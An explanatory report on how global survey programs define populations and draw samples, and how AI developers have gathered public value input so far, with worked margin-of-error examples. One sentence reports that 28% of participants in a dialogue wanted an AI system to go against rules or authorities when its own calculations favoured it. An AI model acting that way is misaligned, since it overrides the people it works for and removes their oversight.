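# Global Survey Programs as Models for Collecting People's Values for AI

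## What the four survey programs are and what AI developers want from them

A cross-national survey program puts the same questionnaire to samples of people in many countries and repeats it periodically, so that researchers can compare answers between places and over time. Four long-running examples are the World Values Survey, the Gallup World Poll, Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Survey and Afrobarometer. Academics, governments and aid agencies have traditionally used these surveys. AI developers now have a reason to study their methods too, because some have begun asking the public how AI systems should behave. *Value input* means the answers, ratings or comments that a developer gathers from people to take their values into account when shaping an AI system's behavior.

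### The four programs

The World Values Survey is the oldest of the four. Research teams have run it in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries according to *World Values Survey (WVS)*, a project page from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. A non-profit association in Stockholm coordinates the work, and a principal investigator in each country raises money for the fieldwork and oversees it. Interviewers question adults aged 18 and over, though a few countries also set an upper age limit. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Together with the European Values Study's own survey, it covered more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to that organization's *New dataset versions*. The eighth wave began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand, and in a call for new investigators the World Values Survey (2025) aimed to cover over 80 countries.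 The official dates for this wave are 2024 to 2026, but Alexander (2022) expects it to finish by the end of 2028 in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, a page about a 2022 grant that also reports on South African fieldwork from late 2024. The data are free, are used mainly by academics, and have contributed to more than 4,000 publications.

Gallup, an American polling and consulting company, started the World Poll in 2005 and surveys most countries every year. It interviews civilian residents aged 15 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and barracks, usually about 1,000 per country. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, adds safety questions to the poll every second year. Its *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) provides the latest full count. In 2025 Gallup put these questions to 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories, face to face in 93, by telephone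 in 46, and through a web questionnaire in China. Gallup claims to cover more than 140 countries and 95% of the world's adults on its product page, *Comprehensive Global Research That Drives Strategic Leadership*, but more than 150 countries and 98% in its methodology document (Gallup, 2025). The 140 countries surveyed in 2025 are the safer figure for planning. Companies, governments and charities buy access or add questions, and the United Nations uses the poll to track some of its development goals, such as those on food insecurity and financial inclusion.

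Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan US research organisation and a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder. Its staff choose the countries and write the questionnaire for the Global Attitudes Survey, then hire contractors to do the interviewing. For the spring 2026 survey, those contractors worked under Gallup, Langer Research Associates and Social Research Centre. The survey covered 45,658 people in 37 countries, a little over 1,200 per country, between 8 February and 13 May 2026 (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026), based on the same survey, gives medians over 36 countries, presumably because it leaves out the United States. Pew interviews adults aged 18 and over who don't live in institutions. It repeats some questions for decades (the series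 on China goes back to 2005) and writes for the public, journalists and policymakers. Including its other international projects, Pew has conducted more than 800,000 interviews in over 110 countries, according to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys* (2021).

Afrobarometer covers one continent in more depth. Three political scientists, Robert Mattes, Michael Bratton and E. Gyimah-Boadi, founded it in 1999 because African leaders claimed to speak for their citizens and hardly anyone had the data to check. It is now a non-profit company based in Accra, and a national partner organisation in each country does the interviewing. According to Afrobarometer's *AB@25*, an anniversary history, the network has grown from 12 countries in its first round to 45 across ten rounds, with more than 400,000 face-to-face interviews. Each national sample has 1,200 to 2,400 adult citizens, who choose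 the language of the interview. Round 10 covered 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. Round 11 opened in Zimbabwe and Gabon in July 2026, and African Wireless Communications' *Afrobarometer launches Round 11 data collection* (2026) gives its target as up to 40 countries, with almost 80% of the continent's people, by the end of 2027. The World Bank uses the data in its governance indicators, and governments use them too. By Afrobarometer's own account, Namibia's president Hage Geingob called for government action after its 2022 findings on gender-based violence. Anyone can download the data free of charge.

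### Why a developer might ask people who do not use its product

AI developers can learn about people's values most cheaply from their own users, by showing them a rating button or inviting them to fill in a form. A developer with users in most countries will soon have answers from most countries, but none from people who have never used its product.

One reason is that AI systems affect people who do not use them. When a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise job applications, or a tenant asks one to draft a complaint about a neighbour, the applicants and the neighbour have a stake in how the system behaves, but they are not its users in that exchange. The other reason is that users may trust AI more than non-users do. In a survey of 37 countries, Gallup found more optimism than concern about AI overall, but adoption and trust varied widely, and people in Western countries expressed high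 levels of worry. People who distrust AI systems probably use them less. If so, a developer that asks only its users how cautious a system should be will hear mostly from people who were comfortable enough to start using it, and will tend to underestimate how much caution the wider public wants, even if it surveys more users of the same kind.

Countries can also differ so much that a pooled answer is of little use. In the spring 2026 survey, Silver and colleagues found that 90% of Pakistanis had a favourable view of China, compared with 11% of Japanese. The median across all 37 countries was 51%, far from both. If a developer asked people how an assistant should discuss the Chinese government, the guidance would depend heavily on which countries the respondents came from. With user feedback, that mix depends on where the product's users are.

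There are fair objections to surveying the general public. Users know what the system does, while someone who has never tried a chatbot has to answer from hearsay. A company may also reasonably feel that it owes more to its customers than to the public. Survey questions also miss detail. Gallup allows only yes-or-no answers to most World Poll questions because people in different cultures use longer scales differently. But much of the input developers want on values concerns cases where the right answer depends on details, such as whether the person asking an assistant about medication doses is a nurse or a worried parent.

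The last of these objections seems the strongest. It suggests using population surveys for broad questions that people can answer without having used the product, and ratings by users or trained judges for the detail. A developer can partly test the worry about hearsay. Before the 2025 fieldwork, Gallup tried out new World Risk Poll questions on 90 people in eight countries to see whether they understood the questions as intended, and a developer could do the same with non-users. Earlier editions of that poll had already included questions about the risks of AI.

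### The vocabulary of sampling

Suppose a town library wants to know whether residents would like it to open on Sundays. It cannot ask everyone, so it has to decide whom to ask, and each basic term describes part of that decision.

The *target population* is everyone the survey is meant to represent. For the library, this might be all residents aged 18 and over, or it might also include teenagers or people who work in the town but live elsewhere. The choice could change the answer on Sundays. The four programs define their target populations differently. The Gallup World Poll can include a 16-year-old in Nairobi or a foreign resident of Accra. Regular Afrobarometer samples exclude the 16-year-old because of age and the foreign resident because they admit only citizens.

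The *sampling frame* is the list, map or set of phone numbers from which the survey organisation draws its sample. The library's obvious frame is its register of card holders. That register leaves out residents without a card, includes people who have moved away, and lists twice anyone who lost a card and got a new one. Hubbard, Lin and colleagues (2016) warn about all of these faults in *Sample Design*, a chapter of guidelines for cross-national surveys. Leaving people out is usually the most serious fault, since duplicates can be removed. A developer's list of accounts is the same type of frame as the card register.

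*Coverage* is the share of the target population that the frame and the fieldwork can reach. If 6,000 of the town's 10,000 adults hold a card, coverage cannot exceed 60%. Worse, some of the other 4,000 may have no card because the library is closed on the one day they are free. Good frames cover much more of the population. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel from a Postal Service address file, and its *Methodology* (2026) cites an estimate that the file covers 90% to 98% of the population.

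A *probability sample* gives everyone in the frame a known, non-zero chance of selection. The library gets one if it numbers the register and has a computer pick 200 people at random. The chances need not be equal, because the library knows them and can compensate by counting some answers more than others. An *opt-in sample* consists of people who volunteered or were recruited without a known chance of selection, like the visitors who fill in a form from a stack on the library's front desk. Commercial online panels work roughly this way. Hubbard and colleagues accept that an opt-in sample can turn out to be unbiased, but they consider the risk of bias extremely high, and they are even more concerned that it can't be measured.

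The line between the two is less clear in practice than in the definition. People have a known chance of being approached by an interviewer, but many of them decline. In Gallup's 2025 fieldwork, the median response rate was 72% in Eastern Africa and 3% in Northern and Western Europe, so the European samples also depend on who is willing to talk. They still have an advantage over the forms on the front desk because the people approached were chosen at random, but the label doesn't guarantee a representative sample.

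The *design effect* is the variance (statistical noise) of a survey's result divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Say the library reduces walking by visiting 20 streets and interviewing ten neighbours on each. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes, ages and working hours, so the tenth interview on a street adds less information than the first. Unequal weights also raise the variance. If the sample has half as many young adults as it should, the library can count each of them twice, but its result then depends heavily on a small number of young people. The *effective sample size* is the number of interviews divided by the design effect. If the design effect is 2, the library's 200 interviews are as precise as 100 from a simple random sample.

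### The margin of error, worked through

These ideas come together in the margin of error that survey organisations print beside their results:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25/n) × √(design effect)

Here n is the number of interviews. If a share p of a simple random sample gives some answer, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. The value of p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when opinion splits evenly, so using 0.25 gives the most cautious figure. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and 95% of repeated samples would give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the margin.

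Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* lists the interview counts and design effects needed to calculate margins of error for the national surveys from 2005–2006 to 2022. Botswana's 2005–2006 survey had 1,000 interviews and a design effect of 1.20, so its margin of error at the 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) × √1.20 = 0.034, or ±3.4 percentage points. For Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2,002 interviews and a design effect of 1.49 give ±2.7 points by the same formula.

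| Survey | Interviews | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana, 2005–2006 | 1,000 | 1.20 | 833 | ±3.4 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2005–2006 | 2,002 | 1.49 | 1,344 | ±2.7 |
| Botswana, 2025 | 1,000 | 1.84 | 543 | ±4.2 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2025 | 1,004 | 1.52 | 661 | ±3.8 |

Bosnia's survey had twice as many interviews as Botswana's, but its margin was only 0.7 of a point narrower. Part of the reason is that the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the interviews. The rest is Bosnia's higher design effect. At Botswana's 1.20, the larger sample would have had a margin of ±2.4 points. If 52% of respondents in either country had agreed with a statement, the survey could not have shown that a majority of the population agreed. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget would do better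 with about 1,000 interviews in more countries than with larger samples in a few, at least while it only needs national figures. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. For 200 young respondents within the 2005–2006 Botswana sample, at the same design effect, the margin would be about ±7.6 points.

The table's 2025 entries, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, show how much the survey design alone can matter. Botswana's sample was the same size as before, but its effective size fell from 833 to 543. Gallup changed how it weights face-to-face surveys in 2021 to correct more fully for unequal chances of selection, which may account for some of the drop.

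All of these margins are too narrow because Gallup computes its published design effect from the weights alone, as n times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the design effect is 1.25 and the effective sample size is 800. This calculation leaves out the similarity between neighbours, although Gallup interviewed people face to face in clusters in both countries. Clustering increases the design effect further, by an amount that varies from question to question.

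Other programs calculate their margins of error differently, so the margins are not directly comparable. Pew's account for clustering and stratification as well as weighting. Afrobarometer's *Surveys and methods* gives margins of ±2 to 3 points for samples of 1,200 to 2,400. The formula gives the same figures with a design effect of 1, but Afrobarometer's interviewers also work in small areas, so its results are probably less precise than the printed margins imply.

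The margin-of-error formula also gives a number for samples to which it does not properly apply. Gallup's 2025 figures for China come from 3,010 members of commercial opt-in panels, and the country list gives them a margin of ±2.4 points, among the smallest in the list. In the same document, Lloyd's Register Foundation cautions against reading intervals for such web samples as conventional margins of sampling error, because nobody knows the respondents' chances of selection. A developer that collects 100,000 ratings from volunteers could also report a margin of ±0.3 points, but it would not measure how much those volunteers differ from everyone else.

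## Whom AI developers have asked about values so far

AI developers have so far collected values mainly from people who were easy to reach online. Four recent examples are a consultation by OpenAI, a week of interviews by Anthropic, a series of online dialogues run by a non-profit that works with both companies, and an American opinion survey for Anthropic.

### Who took part and what they did

In 2025 OpenAI compared its public Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people, and it published the results that August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants came from 19 countries, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could write in their native language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive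 subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. They also scored criteria for a good answer and wrote some of their own.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is a little hard to interpret because the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, and some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Model Spec.

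Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and in a parallel test an AI model did the same. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its internal reviewers also considered risks that rankings of single responses can't reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation under a permissive rule. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists this among the study's limitations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nonetheless presents this type of consultation as a way to gather public feedback.

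Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic reports that it had already tested this interviewer on 1,250 professionals. This time 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories. The most common hope was to do better work (19%), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%). Anthropic says that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it does not name a specific change to Claude's behaviour that came out of them. It has planned a further study of Claude's effects on users' wellbeing.

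The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI among its partners. According to its project page, *Global Dialogues*, it runs its dialogues with Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, and Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies. Participants answer in their own words and vote on each other's answers. The eighth round was about sharing the wealth that AI creates. According to the organisation's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the round had 1,041 participants in 64 countries, and 52% of them preferred a future with guaranteed jobs to one with a guaranteed income. Earlier rounds dealt more directly with how AI systems behave. The organisation's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 28% of participants wanted an AI system to go against existing rules or authorities when its own calculations pointed to a better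 result.

The newest of the four is the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of Americans that the company plans to repeat and eventually extend to other countries. Anthropic (2026) describes it as the company's first time speaking to the general public, including people who do not use AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 members of its online panel in November and December 2025. The questions covered hopes, fears and regulation, but not how a chatbot should answer a particular request.

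| | OpenAI consultation | Anthropic interviews | Global Dialogues, eighth round | Anthropic Public Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | No definition beyond people worldwide | Claude.ai users | The world's population, as a benchmark | US residents aged 16 and over who use the internet |
| Frame | Not stated | All Claude.ai accounts | Prolific's participants | YouGov's online panel |
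| Recruitment | People able to read English | Open invitation for one week | Quotas for world regions | Quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity |
| Mode | Ranking of AI responses, with written reasons | Conversation with an AI interviewer | Online dialogue with voting | Online questionnaire |
| Countries | 19 | 159 | 64 | 1 |
| Languages | English to read, native language to write | 70 | Several, with AI translation | Not stated |
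| People | About 1,000 | 80,508 | 1,041 | 51,993 |
| Weighting | None reported | None reported | None reported | To census figures |
| Stated gaps | Small pool, English readers only, prompts chosen by researchers | Active users who already find AI useful | People without reliable internet; 67% of participants under 35 | Opinions from late 2025 only |
| Use of the result | Some changes to the Model Spec | Further research, general guidance for Claude | Published for developers and governments | Baseline for later surveys |

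None of the four efforts combined randomly chosen people, several countries and questions about specific AI behaviour.

### Why 159 countries are not 159 populations

A survey's country list includes any country where at least one person answered, so the length of the list is a poor measure of coverage. For example, about 38,000 of Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, or 47%, came from North America and Western Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania each supplied about 2,000, although Sub-Saharan Africa has more than twenty times as many people. Central Asia supplied fewer than 500.

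Those who did answer are also unusual for their countries, since they have an internet connection, have an account with one particular company, and accepted an invitation to be interviewed. Anthropic thinks its users are probably biased towards early adopters who are excited about new technology. Its article on the interviews originally stated, "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively." A day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to say that 67% of interviewees had expressed net positive sentiment. The correction is important because a developer could easily have taken the original sentence as a finding about people worldwide.

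The sample can be a good one if Anthropic only wants to know what Claude users think, because its list of every account is a nearly ideal sampling frame. But the article gives only the number of people who took the interview, and readers would also need to know how many Anthropic invited to judge how well the sample represents even Claude users.

The Collective Intelligence Project had 1,041 participants across 64 countries, or about 16 per country, which is too few to estimate opinion within each country precisely. Even with a perfect random sample, the 95% margin of error would be ±24.5 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/16)). If eight out of 16 Kenyans agreed with a statement, true support in Kenya could be from about 26% to 74%. A margin of about three points would require about 1,000 people per country, or 64,000 in total.

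Prolific says it recruits people from each region in proportion to the region's share of the world's population, rather than in equal numbers, so if Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, it supplies 8.5% of the sample. That would be about 88 people in the eighth round, which gives a margin of error of ±10 points for the whole region. Where participants are hard to find, anyone in the region can take part on a first-come, first-served basis, so the mix of countries depends partly on chance.

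The organisation accepts much of this. It says it aims for an overview of regional patterns and that the survey is "not a nationally representative opinion poll". But the same article reports that 75% of participants in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness, corruption and decadence. Indonesia has about 3.5% of the world's people, so a proportional sample would include about 36 Indonesians, and the margin of error for their answers would be about ±16 points. That is too little evidence for a developer to adapt a chatbot for Indonesia.

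### Is the Global Dialogues sample the most representative in the world?

Despite that caution, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 describes the dialogues as "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI systems. The review counts over 10,000 participants in six dialogues, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 7,500 in seven dialogues reported in *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026). The larger figure may include people from the organisation's other projects.

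Hadfield works for the organisation, and his paper provides a way to test its claim. He divides the world's population into groups, such as Nigerian women of a certain age range, and compares each group's share of the sample (p) with its share of the population (q):

score = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

A score of 1 means the sample has exactly the same mix as the population. Suppose a region has two countries, one with 80% of the people and the other with 20%, and a survey interviews equal numbers in each. Both shares are off by 0.3, for a total of 0.6, so the score is 1 − ½ × 0.6 = 0.7.

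Hadfield scored how closely the mix of participants in the Global Dialogues matched the world's population by country, gender and age. The average score was 0.34, which his scale classes as poor. The best achievable score was about 0.79, because people are divided into 2,699 groups and each round has only about 1,000 participants. The World Values Survey matched the world's population less closely, with an average of 0.20 over seven waves, though some of those waves included only about ten countries.

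The score doesn't measure how precise the results are. Hadfield also calculated the effective sample size after weighting each sample to match the world's population. For the Global Dialogues it averaged 189 out of about 1,075 participants, compared with 5,695 for a wave of the World Values Survey. An effective size of 189 gives a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points for worldwide results. When he grouped people by country and by urban or rural residence, the Global Dialogues' effective size fell to about 96, because online samples include so few rural people.

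Survey programs that interview about the same number of people in every country almost inevitably score low for their mix of countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* compares five programs and gives Pew's 2024 survey only 0.56 on this measure, even against just the 35 countries it covered. Pew interviews about as many people in Singapore as in India. An analyst can easily correct for this by giving the Indian answers more weight when calculating a combined figure. The comparison also leaves out the Gallup World Poll, the most obvious other candidate for most representative program.

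A more serious problem is that the score only measures the sample's makeup by age, gender, country and similar traits. Hadfield acknowledges that a sample with a high score can still give biased estimates if the people within each group aren't randomly selected. A 60-year-old woman in rural Kenya who does paid online studies probably differs from most of her neighbours in ways that directly affect her opinion of AI.

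The Global Dialogues are probably much closer to a survey of AI users than to a survey of the world. The eighth round provides some evidence of this. Over half of its participants use AI daily at work and in their personal lives, while Anthropic's survey found that only about 6% of Americans did so in late 2025. The two figures come from different countries, months and question wordings, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The claim that the Global Dialogues are the most representative therefore holds, at best, for their demographic mix compared with the World Values Survey.

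Anthropic calls its Public Record "nationally representative", a more modest claim that also needs qualifying. YouGov's panel includes only people who use the internet, but the weights match the sample to all US residents aged 16 and over. The published margin of ±0.6 points is wider than the ±0.4 for a simple random sample of 51,993. This implies a design effect of about 2, so the national figures are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 26,000. A likely reason is that Anthropic aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, regardless of population, so that it could report on each state, which was a reasonable choice. The margin also assumes random selection, but people choose to join YouGov's panel.

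### The error in asking only users

Suppose that 30% of a country's adults use AI, and that a developer wants to know whether people favour a rule that chatbots should answer questions about medication doses. Among users, 60% are in favour. Among non-users, 40% are. Support in the whole population is then:

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 40% = 18% + 28% = 46%

A developer that asks only its users will find 60% support and conclude that most people want the rule, when only 46% do. This 14-point error equals the non-users' share of the population (70%) multiplied by the difference in support between users and non-users (20 points). Interviewing 100,000 randomly chosen users instead of 1,000 would shrink the margin of error from about ±3 points to about ±0.3 and make the developer more confident, but the estimate would still be 14 points too high.

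Weighting helps only a little. The developer could count its older users more heavily because it has few of them, but they may still think differently from older people who have never tried a chatbot.

The error also varies between countries, which can distort comparisons. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports on a survey in which 37% of Britons and 65% of Spaniards used an AI chatbot weekly. If users and non-users in both countries held the same opinions as in the example, true support would be about 47% in Britain and 53% in Spain. A survey of users would show 60% in both, even though the rule has majority support only in Spain. These shares cover all chatbots, so any single company's customers would be a smaller part of the population.

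The size of the gap between AI users and the general public depends on the question. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of Americans who use AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who do not use AI at all and 64% of all Americans. Surveying only daily work users would therefore have underestimated this worry by 10 points. But on whether the government should be involved in regulating AI, the heaviest users were only three points from the national figure (74% and 71%), so asking only users would have made little difference to the result.

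### The case for user-only and opt-in samples

One advantage of these samples is speed. Anthropic collected 80,508 interviews in a week, while the World Values Survey and its European counterpart needed about five years for 156,000. A developer that wants comments on a model before releasing it cannot wait for a survey wave. Interviews by an AI system also need no human interviewers or travel, so each additional one costs little.

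The answers can also be much more detailed. Many of Anthropic's interviewees began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, some said they wanted more time with their families. A multiple-choice question would probably have recorded only the first answer. OpenAI's participants had to read and compare at least 20 responses, four for each of five prompts, which would be hard to do in a door-to-door interview.

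Users are also better informed. Among the interviewees who talked about unreliability getting in the way of good decisions, 79% had experienced it themselves. About 12% worried that AI is too restricted, and 11% that it is too agreeable. These are among the things a developer can most directly change.

Random selection is also less of a guarantee of a representative sample than it used to be. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel at random and still controls whom it approaches, but the cumulative response rate for its February 2026 survey was only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. The choice of recruiter also affects the results. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares 1,510 Americans from Prolific's "representative sample" option with 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos. Some answers differed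 significantly even after the researchers weighted both groups to match the US census. The comparison cannot by itself establish which group was closer to the truth, but a developer that used only one of them would not have known about the difference.

User-only and opt-in samples seem well suited to finding out which problems and arguments exist, but poorly suited to estimating how many people hold each view. A developer that needs both could keep its large user sample and ask a much smaller random sample of non-users a few of the same questions. In the example above, adding 1,000 non-users to 100,000 users would give an estimate of 46% with a margin of about ±2 points, if the developer knew what share of adults use AI. Finding those non-users would be difficult, because a company has no list of people who aren't its customers.

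## Defining the population and building a sampling frame

Survey programs first define who belongs to the population. Few countries have a complete list of residents that pollsters may use, so the programs then look for the sampling frame that comes closest to covering that population.

### Deciding who counts

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey defined its population as everyone aged 18 and over who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. Countries with a voting age of 16 or 17 could use that as the minimum age instead. Gallup surveys civilians aged 15 and over who live in households. Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* limits the population to citizens of voting age. Pew Research Center's definition varies slightly from place to place, and its *Country-Specific Methodology* gives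 the definition for each survey. The 2025 definitions cover adults aged 18 and over, many with exceptions such as France's overseas regions or Canada's three northern territories.

| | World Values Survey | Gallup World Poll | Afrobarometer | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest age | 18, or the voting age if 16 or 17 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Foreign residents | Included after six months | Included | Left out | Included |
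| Living situation | Private households | Households with their own cooking facilities | Households | Varies; Argentina leaves out collective households |
| Who drops out | Recent arrivals, people in institutions, anyone without a household | Prisoners, soldiers in barracks, students in dormitories, homeless people, nomads | Foreigners, students in dormitories, hospital patients, prisoners, nursing-home residents | People in institutions, residents of some remote territories |

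Afrobarometer surveys only citizens, which suits its original purpose of checking what African leaders claimed about their citizens. This rule suits questions about AI less well, because a chatbot that summarises job applications affects foreign applicants as much as citizens.

Surveys can also miss migrants because of their living arrangements. Gallup excludes group quarters in every country, so it misses a builder who sleeps in a company dormitory. In Myanmar, according to the World Values Survey's *Wave 7* technical report for that country, interviewers counted only people who lived and ate in the household permanently. They left out guests and boarders, and counted absent members only if they came home at least once a week. A young woman from a village who rents a bed in Yangon and goes home twice a year would therefore not be counted in any household.

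The age limit excludes far more people. The census used for Myanmar's survey counted 50.3 million inhabitants, of whom 33.1 million were adults, so a survey of adults covered about two thirds of the population. Gallup's lower age limit includes some of the rest. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Guatemala*, the team there also defined its population as everyone over 15, though the program's rules set a higher minimum age. Comparisons between Guatemala and its neighbours should first exclude respondents below that minimum.

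Leaving out people in institutions matters little for most opinion questions because few people live in them, and permission to interview there is hard to get. It matters more to an AI developer, because students in dormitories are probably among the heaviest users of chatbots, and prisoners and care-home residents may have to live with automated systems they cannot refuse. Even if a national survey of 1,000 people included these groups, it would contain too few people from each to be useful. Small separate surveys would work better, and governments usually have lists of prisons, universities and care homes to sample from.

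A survey can exclude part of its target population by not offering a language they speak. The World Values Survey requires a translation into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak, so people who speak only a smaller language may have no questionnaire they can answer. In 2025, Pew offered 12 languages in India but only English in the United Kingdom and only Castilian Spanish in Spain. A developer could offer more languages than these programs fairly cheaply, since Anthropic's automated interviewer already worked in 70.

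For most efforts to collect people's values, a broad definition of the population is more useful than one that matches another program's. A developer can include all residents aged 15 and over, regardless of citizenship, and record each person's age and nationality. Analysts can later drop the teenagers to compare the results with Pew's, or the non-citizens to compare them with Afrobarometer's, but they cannot add people who were never interviewed. The main drawback is that interviewing minors usually requires a parent's permission. An ordinary national sample would also contain too few 15- to 17-year-olds to report on separately.

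### Lists of people

The simplest frame is a list of named individuals. New Zealand has one that researchers could use, the electoral roll, because the law requires citizens and permanent residents of voting age to enrol. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland*, the team drew a sample several times larger than the 1,200 responses it wanted and mailed each person a paper questionnaire, with up to three follow-up mailings. The roll lists people by electorate from one end of the country to the other, so selecting names at regular intervals spread the sample across the regions.

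A list like this also allows letters to go to 1,200 unrelated addresses, so New Zealand's sample lost no precision to clustering. But the roll leaves out foreign students and workers on temporary visas, whom the program's definition includes after six months. The team also expected too many older people and too few younger ones to reply, which even a perfect list would not prevent.

Few countries offer researchers such a list, and those that do may give access to universities but not to companies. Mexico's team used electoral records as a list of places rather than people. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in México* reports that the team drew 496 of the country's 68,364 electoral sections. Interviewers started from an address in each section and selected blocks and households from there, so they could in principle reach people who were not registered to vote.

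The Mexican register contained 86 million voters in 2018, while census information put the adult population at 80 million in 2015. Population growth may explain most of the difference. But people who have died or emigrated also tend to stay on voter registers, so an area that many people have left can look larger on the register than it is.

### Lists of areas

Where no list of people exists, survey programs list the places where people live. Environmental scientists do something similar when they cannot list everything they study, according to *A grid-based sample design framework for household surveys*. Survey programs usually list census enumeration areas, the small districts into which a statistics office divides a country for its count. Staff select some of these areas, and interviewers visit only those.

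Larger areas should have a larger chance of selection. Lebanon is a useful example because its team had an unusually detailed household database. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon* describes a list of 810,000 households, each marked on aerial images and maps and grouped into clusters of about 100 to 150. The team planned to select 120 clusters and interview ten people in each.

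Sampling with *probability proportional to size* gives every household the same chance of selection and every interviewer team the same amount of work. To select 120 clusters from a population of 810,000 households, a statistician divides 810,000 by 120 to get an interval of 6,750. The statistician then lists the clusters with a running total of households and picks a random starting number below 6,750, such as 2,000. The sample consists of the clusters that contain household numbers 2,000, 8,750, 15,500 and so on. A cluster of 150 households has a 150 in 6,750 chance of selection, and a cluster of 100 has a 100 in 6,750 chance. Interviewers then choose ten households in each selected cluster. A household's overall chance is 150/6,750 × 10/150 in the larger cluster and 100/6,750 × 10/100 in the smaller one, and both equal 1 in 675.

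Sampling with probability proportional to size requires a population count for each area. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes what Gallup does when those counts are limited. With a recent census, Gallup uses probability proportional to size at every stage, down to 100 to 125 clusters. If it has counts only for provinces or districts, it uses them to select at least 33 large areas, then picks smaller areas within those with equal probability. In the worst case, it has little more than the names of villages and wards, and it draws those with equal probability too. A village of 50 households then has the same chance of selection as a village of 500, and with ten interviews in each, a household in the small village is ten times as likely to be in the sample. Analysts can correct for this only if somebody finds out how big the villages are, so Afrobarometer has recorded the population of every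 selected area since its fourth round.

The programs also divide a country into strata, such as provinces split into urban and rural parts, and draw areas separately from each. Afrobarometer does this partly to reduce the risk of missing a distinctive ethnic or language group. In Myanmar, 30% of adults in the covered areas lived in towns, so the team selected 30 urban wards and 70 villages and planned 12 interviews in each.

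The number of interviews per area has a large effect on precision. Gallup approximates the design effect from clustering as 1 + (c − 1) × ρ, where c is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ measures how alike neighbours' answers are. At ρ = 0.1, the value that Gallup uses as an illustration, the designs compare like this:

| Design | Interviews | Areas | Interviews per area | Design effect from clustering | Effective sample size |
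|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, wave 7 | 1,741 | 496 | about 3.5 | 1.25 | about 1,390 |
| Afrobarometer, usual design | 1,200 | 150 | 8 | 1.7 | about 710 |
| Lebanon, wave 7 | 1,200 | 120 | 10 | 1.9 | about 630 |
| Myanmar, wave 7 | 1,200 | 100 | 12 | 2.1 | about 570 |

Mexico's sample was less than 50% larger than Myanmar's, but its interviewers visited about five times as many places, and its effective sample was more than twice as large. The World Values Survey asked for an effective sample of 1,200 in countries with over two million people, and it reports that only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for less. That is hard to reconcile with the designs for Lebanon and Myanmar, which planned 1,200 actual interviews. At ρ = 0.1, Myanmar would have needed about 2,520 interviews to reach an effective sample of 1,200. A developer that commissions fieldwork should ask for the number of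 areas as well as the number of interviews, since a contractor can save money on travel by visiting fewer areas without doing fewer interviews.

### Phone numbers and recruited panels

In richer countries the usual frame is the set of possible phone numbers. Random-digit dialling uses a computer to generate numbers at random, so it can reach unlisted numbers too. Gallup says it interviews by telephone where at least 80% of the population has a phone, and face to face elsewhere. Most of Pew's telephone surveys in 2025 combined landlines and mobiles. Landlines supplied 41% of the sample in Greece and 10% in Sweden, and Pew called only mobiles in Hungary, Poland and South Korea.

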